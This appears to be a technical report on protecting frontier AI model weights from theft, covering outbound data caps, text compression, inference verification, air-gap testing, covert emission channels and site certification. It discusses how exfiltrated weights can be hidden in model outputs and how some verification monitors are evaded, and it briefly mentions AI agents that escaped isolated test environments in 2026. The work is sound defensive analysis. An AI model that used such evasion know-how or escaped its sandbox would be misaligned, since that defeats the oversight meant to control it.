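A lab can rearrange the formula to find the limit. It decides how long the weights must stay safe, divides the effective size by that time, and divides the result among the enclaves. Suppose a 1 TB model has an effective size of 50 GB, one-twentieth of its full size, and the lab wants five years of protection. The total limit is then 10 GB a year, or 1 percent of the full size. On these assumptions, RAND's SL3 example is about right, but the 5 percent in its SL4 example would let the entire effective size out in a year.

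Five years may seem long for a model that better ones will overtake in one or two. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) points out that a leak over months or years may leave the thief with a model that is no longer valuable. This argument is good if the lab mainly fears losing its commercial lead, but weaker if it fears misuse, because a model that can help build a weapon can still do so after it becomes obsolete.

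The lab can accept a shorter minimum time to steal the weights if it trusts its monitoring. If the monitoring has an independent 1 percent chance of catching the theft each day, a thief who needs two months has a 55 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, and one who needs two years has less than a 0.1 percent chance. A slower link therefore makes mediocre monitoring much more useful. But the calculation doesn't apply to attackers whose methods the monitoring can't detect. OC5 probably includes some of these attackers, and the lab can rely only on the cap on outgoing data to slow them.

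A limit of 50 GB a year averages about 13,000 bits a second, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem from the early 1990s. An ordinary gigabit cable could carry the whole terabyte in a little over two hours, so the low-bandwidth cable RAND suggests would have to be far slower than standard network equipment.

A slow link also delays honest users, who tend to need data in bursts. The lab could instead install a fast link with a counter that cuts it off once the month's allowance is gone. That is more convenient, but the lab then has to prevent an attacker from resetting the counter, and a thief could take a whole month's allowance in minutes. If the lab keeps a constant rate limit and sets it for the busiest hour, a thief can use the spare capacity at other times. With a limit three times the average traffic, a thief can use two-thirds of the link most of the time without slowing anyone down.

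### When the model does the research

Using a model only for research inside the company removes the customers' traffic, but it may not make the outputs small.

Suppose a lab runs 30,000 AI agents at once, each writing 50 tokens a second at 4 bytes a token. Together they produce 6 megabytes a second. A link fast enough to carry all of that out of the enclave could also carry 1 TB in about two days, or an effective 100 GB in under five hours. The agents would use up a month's share of RAND's 5 percent cap in 12 minutes, and the assumption behind SC-7(10) would be false.

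A company that sells access to its model has the same problem. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB, so a limit alone would delay a theft by about a day. A commenter pointed out that a thief who used the whole link for a day would block every customer's request, which somebody would surely notice, but a thief could avoid blocking requests by hiding the data inside the answers.

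To stay within 50 GB a year, the 30,000 agents would have to send out less than one part in 3,700 of what they write. Each agent could send about 1,100 tokens a day, or roughly 850 words, of the more than 4 million tokens it writes.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing outgoing data by keeping the model's thinking inside the enclave. If final answers make up a tenth of the text, this reduces the outflow tenfold, which is far too little.

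The other suggestions could reduce outgoing data much more, but each has a drawback. If the model sends out a 500-token plan and a weaker model outside turns it into a 20,000-token program, the lab cuts outgoing data by a factor of 40, but the quality of the code then depends on the weaker model. The lab could also run the experiments inside the enclave and let out only the conclusions, but it would then have to either review all the AI-written code or let unreviewed code run next to the weights.

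### Compressing what leaves

Language models can compress text very well, because when a model can predict the next word, very little data is needed to specify which word it was. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) studied how far this compression can go, partly so that labs could set tighter limits. A lab can lower its cap if its legitimate traffic takes up less data, and weights are generally harder to compress than text.

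The paper tests three compression methods. The safest is lossless, so the receiver gets exactly the same text. It uses a 7-billion-parameter model with small add-ons trained for particular topics, and it reduced real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size. That figure is based on tokens stored in about 2 bytes each. Compared with the 4 bytes per token assumed here, the reduction is about 20-fold.

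Asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compression also helped. On competition mathematics problems, this brought the size down to between 3 and 4 percent, or roughly a 50- to 60-fold saving by the measure used here. Some of this saving overlaps with the saving from removing the thinking, because the original solutions included a lot of working. Programs and experimental results may not shrink as much.

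The table shows the effect of these savings for the 30,000 agents and a 1 TB model, assuming the lab sets the cap at exactly what the agents need.

| What leaves the enclave | Amount per year | Time to copy an effective 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agents write | 189 TB | Under 5 hours |
| Final answers only, assumed to be a tenth | 19 TB | 2 days |
| Final answers with lossless compression | About 950 GB | 39 days |
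| Final answers, rewritten briefly and compressed | About 340 GB | 3.5 months |
| RAND's 5 percent example | 50 GB | 2 years |

Even the optimistic estimate in the fourth row is about seven times too high. The lab could close the gap by letting out only one answer in seven. A larger model would also help, since 5 percent of a 7 TB model is 350 GB. So whether SC-7(10) works under heavy use depends greatly on the model's size, and labs that make their models smaller and more efficient will find it harder to meet.

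The third method sends far less data. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the large model inside sends back only the answers to those questions, ten bits in total. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the large model's side can run the same small model to predict them. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a layered arrangement in which the strongest model communicates only this way and a weaker "gateway" model writes the text that people read.

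Ten bits is about 500 to 3,500 times smaller than the full answers in the paper's tests, so using ten-bit answers and removing the thinking would together bring the agents under the cap. The small model was tested on problems that it had failed and the large model could solve. With the ten bits, it solved between 23 and 72 percent of them on the easier tests and between 7 and 38 percent on the harder ones. Much of that improvement didn't come from the large model. When the small model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on several tests, and better on one set of competition problems. In the main experiment the large model was also given the correct solution before it answered, which it wouldn't have in real research. The method may be useful for checking a step in an argument, but there is little reason to think it could support a research programme.

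Compression also has practical difficulties. For lossless compression, the computers at both ends must make exactly the same predictions, and tiny differences in hardware or arithmetic can make the rest of a message unreadable. Compressed text also looks random, so equipment that searches for hidden data has to decompress it first. An attacker who controls the compressing machine can put anything in the stream. The lab should therefore inspect the text before compressing it, and compress it on a separate machine.

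### Checking that the answers are genuine

If a lab can't make its outputs small enough, it can try to reduce how much stolen data they can carry. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposed running a small language model over outgoing text and flagging messages to which the model assigns a very low probability. This takes little compute and catches crude attempts, such as weights sent as long strings of numbers, but a capable attacker can hide data in text that reads naturally.

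Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a stronger check. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should produce almost the same text. To hide data in an answer, a thief has to change some of the tokens, and the second computer can measure how unlikely each change is. The thief can hide data without being detected only in the kind of small differences that also occur between normal runs.

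On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. In the paper's example of a 1 TB model with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, the check extends the time needed to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200. (The paper prints the unit as gigabits, but the result only works with gigabytes.) The example uses the full size of the weights, and applying RAND's tenfold discount would reduce the 200 days to 20.

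The stated false alarm rate is 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. With thousands of agents at work, the difference could determine whether the security team investigates the alarms or learns to ignore them.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a running score that the lab can check after every answer, while the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance. In tests on four models, the score quickly exposed attackers who didn't know the seed. Attackers who knew it were harder to detect, and some who hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token remained undetected after 250 answers.

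The paper suggests that such a leak could be slow enough to protect the weights as a whole, depending on how much text leaves. The 30,000 agents write 1.5 million tokens a second. At 0.03 bits a token, a thief would get about 5.6 kilobytes a second, enough to copy an effective 100 GB in seven months. If the thinking is removed and only the final answers leave, copying that much at the same rate per token takes more than five years. Verification and removing the thinking could therefore slow the leak enough together, though neither would alone, provided a faster leak would be noticed. A test that continues past 250 answers might also catch the slow leak, since evidence can keep accumulating.

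The second computer needs its own copy of the weights, so it belongs inside the enclave, on hardware that the attacker hasn't also compromised. It needs less computing power than the first, because checking finished text is typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing it. But this method only covers text that the model generates in the usual way. Training measurements and interpretability results come from other programs, so the lab needs a strict cap on them however it handles the model's answers. The method also doesn't help if the model reveals its weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the second computer would produce the same text.

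### Where the experts disagree

RAND described a "heated debate" over output limits. Some of its experts thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

The experts may disagree partly because they imagined different kinds of work. The first group is right about 50 researchers who mostly read text, since even a cap of 1 percent a year is more than they need. But if a 1 TB model writes a terabyte of text a day, the second group is right, because a cap high enough for legitimate traffic would hardly delay a thief. RAND didn't say which uses the experts had in mind, and in 2024 it had few results on compressing or verifying outputs to show them.

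Rinberg writes that Anthropic has since adopted upload limits to prevent the theft of weights. Because Anthropic also serves customers, this is some evidence that a company can limit uploads without ruining its business. Whether the limit would stop a top state attacker depends on how low it is, so its adoption alone isn't evidence that it would.

A cap does not protect small secrets. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a page describing a new training method can leave the network in under a minute, and a 256-bit encryption key in less than a third of a second. A thief who has copied an encrypted drive of weights may need only the key to read it, so the lab should keep its keys in hardware that never releases them to the machines behind the cap.

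## Testing whether isolation holds, and at what scale

A limit on outbound data protects the weights only if they have no other way out. A technician can leave a cable connected after a repair, and a spy can add one on purpose. Neither cable will appear on the plans, so a lab has to test the actual site's isolation for as long as the weights are there.

### Trying to break out

From SL4 upwards, RAND asks for two kinds of exfiltration test. In the automated one, a program that the lab has placed inside the protected setup keeps trying to copy itself and to contact a server on the internet. If the program reaches the server, the network has a connection it shouldn't have. Some practitioners call this blue-dye testing, and according to RAND many Secret and Top Secret government networks already do it.

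In the manual test, a team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get information out, and the lab then closes the routes the team finds. The team can try methods that nobody would program in advance, such as hiding data in a file that colleagues routinely approve for removal.

Silence from the automated test can mean that the network is isolated or that the test program has crashed. To check that the alarm works, the lab should also run the program on a machine deliberately connected to the outside, far from any weights. The program behaves much like malware, and the lab would have to sign it before it could run inside a Weight Enclave, so an attacker who took it over would have an approved program next to the weights. The program should therefore be very small and send only an identifying number. A second, unsigned version would show whether the machines refuse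 unapproved code.

RAND also wants outside experts to attack the site. Starting at SL3, this red team gets substantial funding, the system's design and source code, and employee credentials. The credentials let the team show what a blackmailed employee could do, since it can't lawfully blackmail one. SL4 adds attempts to break into the building and requires a team with a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services.

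The SL5 standard is much less specific. Control SC-7(10), which also contains the outbound limit, requires organisations to conduct exfiltration tests but leaves the frequency blank. Thiergart and colleagues fill in the blanks in many other controls but not this one. Their guidance also doesn't describe what a test should involve, so a lab could argue that running one script a year complies.

The requirements for testing hardware are more detailed. Before a lab accepts a delivery of accelerators, it tests a sample to check that the host computer can't read the chips' memory, that the chips produce valid cryptographic proof of their state, and that they reject unsigned firmware. The lab also physically inspects critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as X-rays and electrical testing.

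Testing a sample of chips works well for finding a fault that affects every chip, but a spy may need to tamper with only a few. If ten chips in a delivery of 100,000 are compromised and the lab tests 1,000, it has less than a 10 percent chance of including even one of the ten. For a 95 percent chance, it would have to test about 26,000.

The table lists what each test can and cannot reveal about a covert state operation.

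| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attempts to reach the internet | Forgotten cables, wrong settings and unauthorised links that are open when the program runs | A link that reaches only the attacker's server, data on a disk, radio emissions |
| Manual attempts from inside | Weak approval procedures and any unusual route the team thinks of | Methods that only a state knows |
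| Attempts to break into the building | Doors, guards and alarms that fail | An employee who has secretly worked for a foreign service for years |
| Device inspections | Drill holes, replaced cables and added parts | Changes inside a chip |
| Tests on a sample of accelerators | Security features that don't work | A tampered chip outside the sample, or one that behaves normally until it receives a signal |

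### What a clean result is worth

A lab knows that its isolation has failed if a red team gets data out, but it learns much less if the team can't. How much it learns in that case depends on how closely the team resembles the real attacker.

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its site has a route a top state could use. If a red team that would find such a route 60 percent of the time finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 29 percent. But if the route relies on a method that nobody outside the state knows, the team might find it only 5 percent of the time. Finding nothing would then lower the chance only to just under 49 percent. Hiring a second team with the same training would hardly help, because it would probably miss the same routes.

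No red team can match an OC5 operation's 1,000 people, years of work and access built up over decades. The lab can partly make up for this by giving the team access that such an operation might have gained, such as control of one enclave server or a key that signs enclave code. It can then measure how much data the team removes before anyone notices. RAND's rules allow this, since the team can generally have any access that lets it test a different part of the system. The test shows how much the lab would lose if a state got a signing key, but not how likely that is.

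Red-team exercises can also test the monitoring. At SL4, RAND wants the lab to send its monitoring logs through one-way links to a separate network, so that an intruder can't edit them, and to investigate any communication that doesn't fit a small set of well-understood behaviours. If a red team moves data out and the logs show nothing unusual, then normal-looking logs from other weeks aren't good evidence that no data left. The test only works if the people watching the logs don't know when it will happen.

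RAND also suggests honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it. These could reveal a real intruder between tests, but many of the experts thought they were ineffective. A state that has spent years studying a lab may well know which copy is real.

### How often to test

How often to test depends on how quickly the weights could leave through an accidental connection. A gigabit link can carry an effective copy of a 1 TB model, compressed to 100 GB, in a little over 13 minutes. If a technician connects a debugging laptop to the wrong socket for an hour, a brief weekly test at a random time has a 0.6 percent chance of happening during that hour.

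An automated program should try to reach the outside every few minutes, and its alarm should cut the connection without waiting for a person. This matters most in RAND's isolated network, where machines with the raw weights could be directly behind a stray link. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, a stray link in the outer network would still leave the enclave's hardware limit between the weights and the outside, but a stray link from the enclave would bypass that limit.

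Manual tests can't run every few minutes, and they are most useful when something has changed. A lab could schedule one after each hardware delivery, each new link between sites and each change to the procedure for removing data, and at random times in between.

### How attackers have crossed air gaps

The best public record of attacks on isolated networks comes from the Slovak security company ESET (2021). It compared all 17 publicly known malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) that could carry data between an isolated system and an attacker. The frameworks span 15 years. ESET relied mainly on reports that more than ten organisations had published, and did some analysis of its own to confirm technical details. Three of the frameworks appear only in leaked documents about the CIA's tools, so ESET had no samples of them to examine.

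All 17 frameworks were spying tools that attacked Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. Most first infected a computer with an internet connection. When an employee plugged a USB drive into that computer, the malware hid on the drive, which the employee then carried to the isolated network. In rarer cases, no connected computer was involved, and someone on site apparently had to bring in the infected drive and collect the stolen data. About half of the frameworks could only send data out. The others could also receive commands, though usually only a few simple ones.

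Under RAND's SL4 rules, the lab removes its USB ports or fills them with epoxy, which would have blocked the route that all 17 attack frameworks used. But the lab still has to bring in training data and software, perhaps on disks, and both security frameworks allow some data to leave on physical media. The lab should therefore keep every disk that comes in, and send data out only on new disks written by a separate machine.

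There is much less evidence on how often air gaps fail. ESET counted tools rather than successful thefts, and nobody knows how many isolated networks the tools failed to enter. The count also leaves out undiscovered tools. Security companies discover most new malware through reports their products send from customers' computers, and computers on an isolated network send no such reports. ESET noted that several of the frameworks had been active for many years before anyone exposed them.

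AI labs, whose training clusters mostly run Linux, can also take little comfort from the fact that all 17 attacked Windows. States that wanted diplomatic or military documents had good reason to concentrate on Windows, and valuable weights on isolated Linux machines would give them a reason to build tools for Linux, if they haven't already.

Attackers have continued to use USB drives since 2021. In ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024), the company described a group that had targeted isolated systems at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus since at least August 2019, five years before the report came out. The same group attacked a government organisation in an EU country several times between May 2022 and March 2024. (TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reported thefts from several European governments,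 which is broader than the two victims in ESET's summary.)

Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes a North Korean group's campaign, which the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. The group's tools can use removable drives to carry commands into an air-gapped network and stolen files out. Park doesn't identify an isolated network that the tools reached, so the report is better evidence that states still invest in crossing air gaps than that they succeed.

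Two older cases show how much the effort an attacker needs can vary. RAND reports that Agent.btz, the malware that infected the US Defense Department in 2008, came from a USB device found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. Getting Stuxnet into Iran's Natanz nuclear site was much harder. According to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside with a USB device, and attacked five suppliers first. An automated exfiltration test would not have caught the mechanic, because the malware didn't need a network connection to get in.

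(The AI agents that escaped from supposedly isolated test environments in 2026 don't belong in this record, because software enforced the isolation and their escapes didn't test an air gap.)

### Leaks without an attacker

Isolated networks can also connect to the outside by accident. One expert told RAND that there were about 300 unintended communication events a year on the classified networks with automated testing. This is the only figure of its kind in RAND's report, and it does not necessarily mean that an air gap fails almost every day.

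The figure of 300 events a year is a weak basis for that conclusion. The expert is unnamed, and RAND gives no second source, doesn't define an event and doesn't say how long the events lasted. It is also unclear whether the 300 events happened on each network or on all of them together. The size of the network matters just as much, because 300 events a year means each computer connects to the outside on average once every 333 years on a network of 100,000 computers, but once every 20 months on a network of 500.

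Still, the figure is plausible as a rough order of magnitude for a large organisation, where people constantly move, repair and replace equipment. The automated tests also seem worthwhile, since they presumably found these events. A lab that installs the test program and never receives a signal should check that the program works before concluding that its isolation holds.

An audit of a real classified network supports the general worry but provides no evidence about the number. In 2019, the DoD Inspector General examined safeguards at access points to SIPRNet, the US military's network for information classified as Secret, and found problems in the Army, Navy and Air Force. In a passage quoted in FedScoop's *DOD IG*, the auditors warned that the problems could "lead to accidental or negligent exposure of classified information". They were describing a risk, not a known leak. SIPRNet reaches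 many places, and each additional access point is another place where someone can make a mistake, as it would be in an SL5 Network with several remote offices.

### Why emissions threaten keys more than weights

A computer gives off radio waves, sound and heat, and its power use varies slightly. All of these can carry information through a wall without a cable. Attackers can listen for signals that a computation produces by itself, which is a side-channel attack, or they can get malware onto the machine and have it vary the emissions to send a message, which is a covert channel.

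Mordechai Guri, a researcher at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, has built and measured many covert channels. Published data rates vary widely, but most are very low compared with a network's. In his group's experiments, a cable inside the machine sent about 1 bit a second, radio signals from its memory carried about 100, and the power line carried up to about 1,000. Researchers at Korea University sent about 20 bits a second through a computer's internal speaker.

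The table shows how long it would take to send an effective copy of a 1 TB model, or an encryption key, at each rate.

| Data rate | Time to send 100 GB | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit a second | 25,000 years | 4 minutes |
| 20 bits a second | 1,300 years | 13 seconds |
| 100 bits a second | 250 years | 2.6 seconds |
| 1,000 bits a second | 25 years | A quarter of a second |

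Emissions threaten keys more than weights. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through emissions, but that an attacker could steal a key that decrypts the weights or gives access to them. In one experiment RAND cites, researchers used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside the room.

A thief who steals a key also needs either a copy of the encrypted weights, for example from a drive that a courier carries between two enclaves, or a way to use the key on a machine inside an enclave. A lab that protects its emissions badly can therefore still be safe if nobody can get the encrypted copies, but it has lost one of its layers of defense.

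The 25 years in the last row is the time needed by an attacker with only one channel. A large cluster has thousands of machines, and an attacker who infected 1,000 of them and received a separate signal from each at 1,000 bits a second would finish the copy in a little over nine days. This would be very hard, because many of these signals travel only a few metres and would interfere with each other, and the site should have shielding. But the argument that weights are too large to leak through emissions is weaker for a whole data hall than for a single computer. The lab should measure what gets through the walls while the real machines are running, since the shielding may have gaps that only show up after installation.

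ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that used a covert physical channel to cross an air gap, and it advised defenders to deal with USB drives before these more exotic methods. RAND lists badBIOS as an example of communication across an air gap. A researcher reported this malware in 2013 and suspected that it communicated by sound, but nobody has independently confirmed the case.

ESET's advice is sound for most organisations but less suited to SL5, where the lab has already dealt with USB drives and the attacker knows it. The absence of confirmed cases is also weak evidence about OC5, because these are the attacks that a state would keep secret and that leave the fewest traces. Passive listening may leave none. RAND cites a 1988 US Navy manual which said that foreign governments continually attacked American facilities to exploit emissions, so the threat existed long before AI weights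 were valuable.

### What has already run in isolation

Governments have run large isolated computer systems for decades, so we know it is possible. How relevant this precedent is to an AI lab depends on how closely those systems resemble a frontier training site.

The closest match in hardware is El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that simulates nuclear weapons on a classified network. It has about 44,500 chips, each combining an ordinary processor with an accelerator, and draws about 30 megawatts. Its largest jobs resemble AI training in that thousands of chips must constantly exchange data to make progress. El Capitan therefore shows that a machine can run this kind of work at tens of megawatts without an internet connection.

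Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the largest AI data center in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. That is about 30 times as much power as El Capitan uses.

The weapons laboratories also run simulation programs that they develop over many years, while AI researchers change their training code all the time. Livermore ran unclassified science on El Capitan before moving the machine to classified work, so it could find early faults while outsiders still had access. An AI lab could do the same with a new cluster, but it would then have to check the machines for anything an attacker might have left during the open period.

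Isolated clouds are a better match for the way AI companies work. Amazon has operated a cloud for Top Secret American intelligence work since 2014, which shows that a commercial provider can maintain many different services on an isolated network for more than a decade. Amazon doesn't publish how much power this cloud uses. In November 2025, the company announced plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers. If it builds all of it, the total would exceed the capacity of the largest AI site of 2026. But the new capacity is for several regions, including a less sensitive one connected to the internet, so only part of it will be isolated.

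Frontier models also already run on classified networks. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 in a cloud isolated from the internet for US intelligence agencies. The work took 18 months, and about 10,000 people could in theory have access. The model could read users' files but did not learn from them. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the laboratory later moved to a classified network. In June 2025, Anthropic announced that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using its Claude Gov models in classified environments.

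These cases show that people can use a frontier model without an outside connection, but not that anyone has isolated every copy of one. RAND's SL5 rules apply to every copy of the weights. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on connected machines and continued to serve it to the public, so a thief could target those copies instead of the one in the isolated cloud. Installing a model on a classified network adds another copy, which someone has to carry there.

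| | El Capitan | GPT-4 in the isolated cloud | A frontier training site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | About 30 MW | Not public | Up to about 946 MW |
| People who use it | Scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories | Up to about 10,000 intelligence staff | The lab's researchers, and increasingly its AI agents |
| Rate of change | Programs that last for many years | A static model | New code and new checkpoints every day |
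| Main work | Physics simulation | Answering users' requests | Training, experiments and internal use |

None of these systems is both as large and as fast-changing as the one in the last column. The precedents also can't show how well isolation works against the most capable states, because governments don't usually announce thefts from classified networks. A system that has run for ten years without a known breach may have been secure, or it may have had a breach that nobody noticed or disclosed.

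Classified networks aren't built to the SL5 rules either. Many of them exchange files with less sensitive networks through approved guards, devices that inspect what passes through them. The SL5 Network is not allowed to connect to any outside network, so a government design would need changes before a lab could use it.

### What gets harder with size

Some parts of isolation get easier as a site grows. A wall around a large building costs less per chip than a wall around a small one, and the outbound limit works better for a larger model. But work that people must do machine by machine gets much harder.

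RAND wants staff to inspect every device in the isolated network meticulously and frequently, for example every week. Suppose a site the size of Colossus 2 holds 500,000 accelerators, with eight in each server, and inspecting a server takes ten minutes. A full round would take more than 10,000 working hours, so weekly inspections would require about 260 full-time staff. RAND also doesn't let anyone work with the system alone, which doubles the number to about 520. El Capitan, which has about 11,000 servers, would need about 90 people under the same rules.

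Hiring 520 inspectors for the most sensitive rooms would create a new risk, since a foreign service could recruit any of them. The lab could instead lock the accelerators in sealed racks of 72 and have inspectors check the seals, which would reduce the team to about 60 people. Inspectors who checked only the seals wouldn't notice parts tampered with before the racks were closed, so the lab would depend more on its checks at delivery.

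Repairs also grow with scale. If 5 percent of the 500,000 accelerators fail each year, the lab has to replace nearly 70 a day. Each new chip has to pass the tampering checks, and each old one might still contain data. RAND warns that discarded storage devices give attackers an easy, low-risk opportunity, so a careful lab would destroy failed equipment on site instead of returning it to the manufacturer. At El Capitan's size, the same failure rate would mean about six chips a day, which a small team could examine one by one.

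Bringing software into the isolated network may be the hardest part to scale. A static model needs only one delivery, but a lab that trains new models needs new data, tools and security updates every week, and each delivery gives an attacker a chance to get something in. If the lab delays updates to examine them, its machines run with known flaws for longer. Those flaws are less dangerous on an isolated network than on a connected one, but malware that arrives on a disk can still use them. An ESET researcher made the same point about existing air gaps, saying they don't stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits".

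AI agents would add to all of this, because a lab that automates its research would have thousands of them writing and running code inside the isolated network at all hours. The people who use classified computers today, by contrast, type requests and read the answers. No public precedent shows how often agents would trigger false alarms, or whether a security team could tell an agent's odd but harmless experiment from an intrusion.

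No frontier training run is publicly known to have met the SL5 isolation rules. The evidence is indirect, because no laboratory publishes enough about its network for outsiders to check. But RAND in 2024, Nevo in 2025, and Thiergart and colleagues in 2026 all treated SL5 as a level nobody had reached. A government could have run such a project in secret, but the power and number of chips it needed would make it hard to hide.

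A lab could begin to fill this gap without building a 946-megawatt site by retraining one of its older models on an isolated cluster about the size of El Capitan. Comparing that run with the original, which used connected machines, would measure how much isolation slows the work. The lab could also count the accidental connections per machine, the hours inspections take and the routes a red team finds. An older model would be less of a loss if the isolation failed, though for the same reason a top state might not bother to attack it.

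## Certifying a site and comparing company and government rules

RAND doesn't specify who should weigh the test results and declare that a site meets the highest level, SL5. Its benchmarks include no compliance process, and its SL5 list calls for protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI without requiring the government to accredit the site.

Thiergart and colleagues let the developer certify its own site. They adapt the ICD 705 building rules, replacing the government's accrediting official with the company's chief security officer or site security manager. However, in an appendix, they list as an open question whether self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation.

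The arrangement is also part of the rules for buildings, so it only covers who may approve a Red Zone's physical features, such as walls and alarms. Version 0.1 doesn't specify who decides whether the network has no outside connections, whether the outbound limit is low enough, or whether the site as a whole meets the standard. Presumably the chief security officer would decide these too. If the lab rents its data centre, "site security manager" could mean an employee of the landlord.

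### How the government accredits a classified room

American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). Someone outside the project can stop it at almost every stage of the government's process for certifying a SCIF.

| Stage | Government SCIF | SL5 standard, version 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Need | An agency confirms that it needs the room, and an accrediting official oversees the project | The company decides which of its models need protection |
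| Plans | The official approves the design and a construction security plan before work starts | No outside approval |
| Emissions | A certified government specialist reviews the design and recommends countermeasures | The company decides, and the amount of shielding is still an open question |
| Construction | The site security manager supervises the work and reports problems to the official | The manager may supervise the work and later approve it |
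| Decision | The official or a representative inspects the room, reviews the documents, and grants or refuses accreditation | The chief security officer or site security manager decides |
| Computers | A separate official authorises the systems inside | Nobody named |
| Afterwards | The official inspects the room periodically and can withdraw the accreditation | No stated schedule or penalty |

The site security manager's role changes most. In the government's process, the manager prepares the security plan and tells the accrediting official where the building falls short. Thiergart and colleagues would let the manager also decide whether to certify the site, so someone who overlooked a gap in a wall could then approve the building.

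Agencies generally accept each other's accreditations, which saves them from repeating the process. A lab has much less reason to accept a competitor's self-certification. This matters if several companies share a site or one sends its weights to another's data centre.

A lab can't get government accreditation for a site just by applying. Accreditation is for rooms that hold classified information, so the lab would need an agency to sponsor it, usually through a classified contract. The accreditation would then cover the room where the lab handles the government's information, which might not be the room that holds the lab's model weights.

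### What self-certification is worth

Self-certification has some advantages. The chief security officer knows the site better than an outside assessor would, and each assessor is one more person who learns its weaknesses. A company that certifies itself can also act quickly, which suits the Task Force's aim of putting SL5 in place within six months.

But the officer works for the company that wants the certificate. Suppose 20 percent of the sites that seek certification meet the standard. If an independent assessor passes 90 percent of the good sites and 10 percent of the bad ones, a site that passes has a 69 percent chance of being good. If an officer under pressure passes 95 percent of the good sites and 60 percent of the bad ones, the chance is 28 percent, not much higher than the 20 percent before any assessment. These rates are invented, but they show that a certificate is weak evidence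 that a site meets the standard if the person who issues it often approves bad sites.

The Pentagon has had trouble with self-certification. It let contractors attest to their own compliance with NIST SP 800-171, a set of rules for protecting sensitive unclassified information. In 2019 its Inspector General found that contractors weren't consistently following the rules, and the Pentagon has since introduced outside assessments for much of this work. A frontier lab with a large security team may be more careful than an average defence contractor, but it would be certifying itself against much harder rules, with more money at stake if it failed.

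Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a framework for protecting research know-how. At the second-highest level, a company divides its secrets into compartments and has independent assessors look for ways around the barriers between them. The company tracks the problems they find, and a further assessment checks the fixes.

A lab could do the same for its isolated network without waiting for a government scheme. An outside team could trace every cable, watch an exfiltration test and report to the lab's board instead of the chief security officer. The lab would have to vet the team as carefully as its own staff and keep the full report inside the isolated network, since a list of the site's weaknesses would help a spy.

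The choice of assessors could affect the verdict. Among the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, some with a background in traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical measures, such as shielding, were necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential. The workshop had only 20 participants, too few to show how common either view is, but a lab could get a lenient verdict by hiring assessors who doubt that such measures are needed. A team with both backgrounds would be harder to accuse of leniency.

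Assessors will also need somewhere to practise. According to Thiergart's profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, her team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. An assessor could hide faults in a mock site and count how many an inspection finds, which would replace the invented rates above with measured ones.

### Encryption, shielding and vetting

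Thiergart and colleagues leave open several technical questions that a site's assessor must settle. One is whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 encryptors are good enough for links between sites or a lab needs NSA Type 1 equipment.

For FIPS 140-3 certification, an accredited laboratory tests the cryptographic module, which encrypts the data and protects the keys. A state would probably attack the rest of the device rather than the encryption, and the test doesn't establish that those other parts are free of zero-days. For Type 1, the NSA certifies the equipment to protect classified information and can draw on secret knowledge of how states attack such devices. But an AI lab using Type 1 equipment would depend on the government to supply it and have to follow the government's handling rules.

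A middle option is to copy more of the NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme, from which Thiergart and colleagues take the "Rule of Two". The programme lets government users protect classified data with two layers of commercial products. The products must be on an NSA list and fit a published NSA design, and the user registers the finished system. The SL5 standard includes the two layers but not the other conditions. An assessor could ask a lab to buy from the list and follow the published design, even if the NSA wouldn't register a purely private network. A lab that keeps everything at one site avoids the problem because it has no links between sites to encrypt.

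An assessor also has to decide whether an enclave's racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding. If a lab proposes 60 decibels instead, the weaker shielding would let through 10,000 times as much power. Because a signal's power falls with the square of the distance in open air, a spy could pick up the same signal from 100 times as far away, for example from 200 metres instead of 2.

The lab can fairly argue that the building's own shielding makes up for weaker racks against a listener in the street, provided someone has measured the racks and building together while the machines are running. The building's shielding doesn't help against a compromised device inside, a few metres from the rack. An assessor should therefore accept weaker racks only if the lab has ruled out listeners on both sides of the outer wall.

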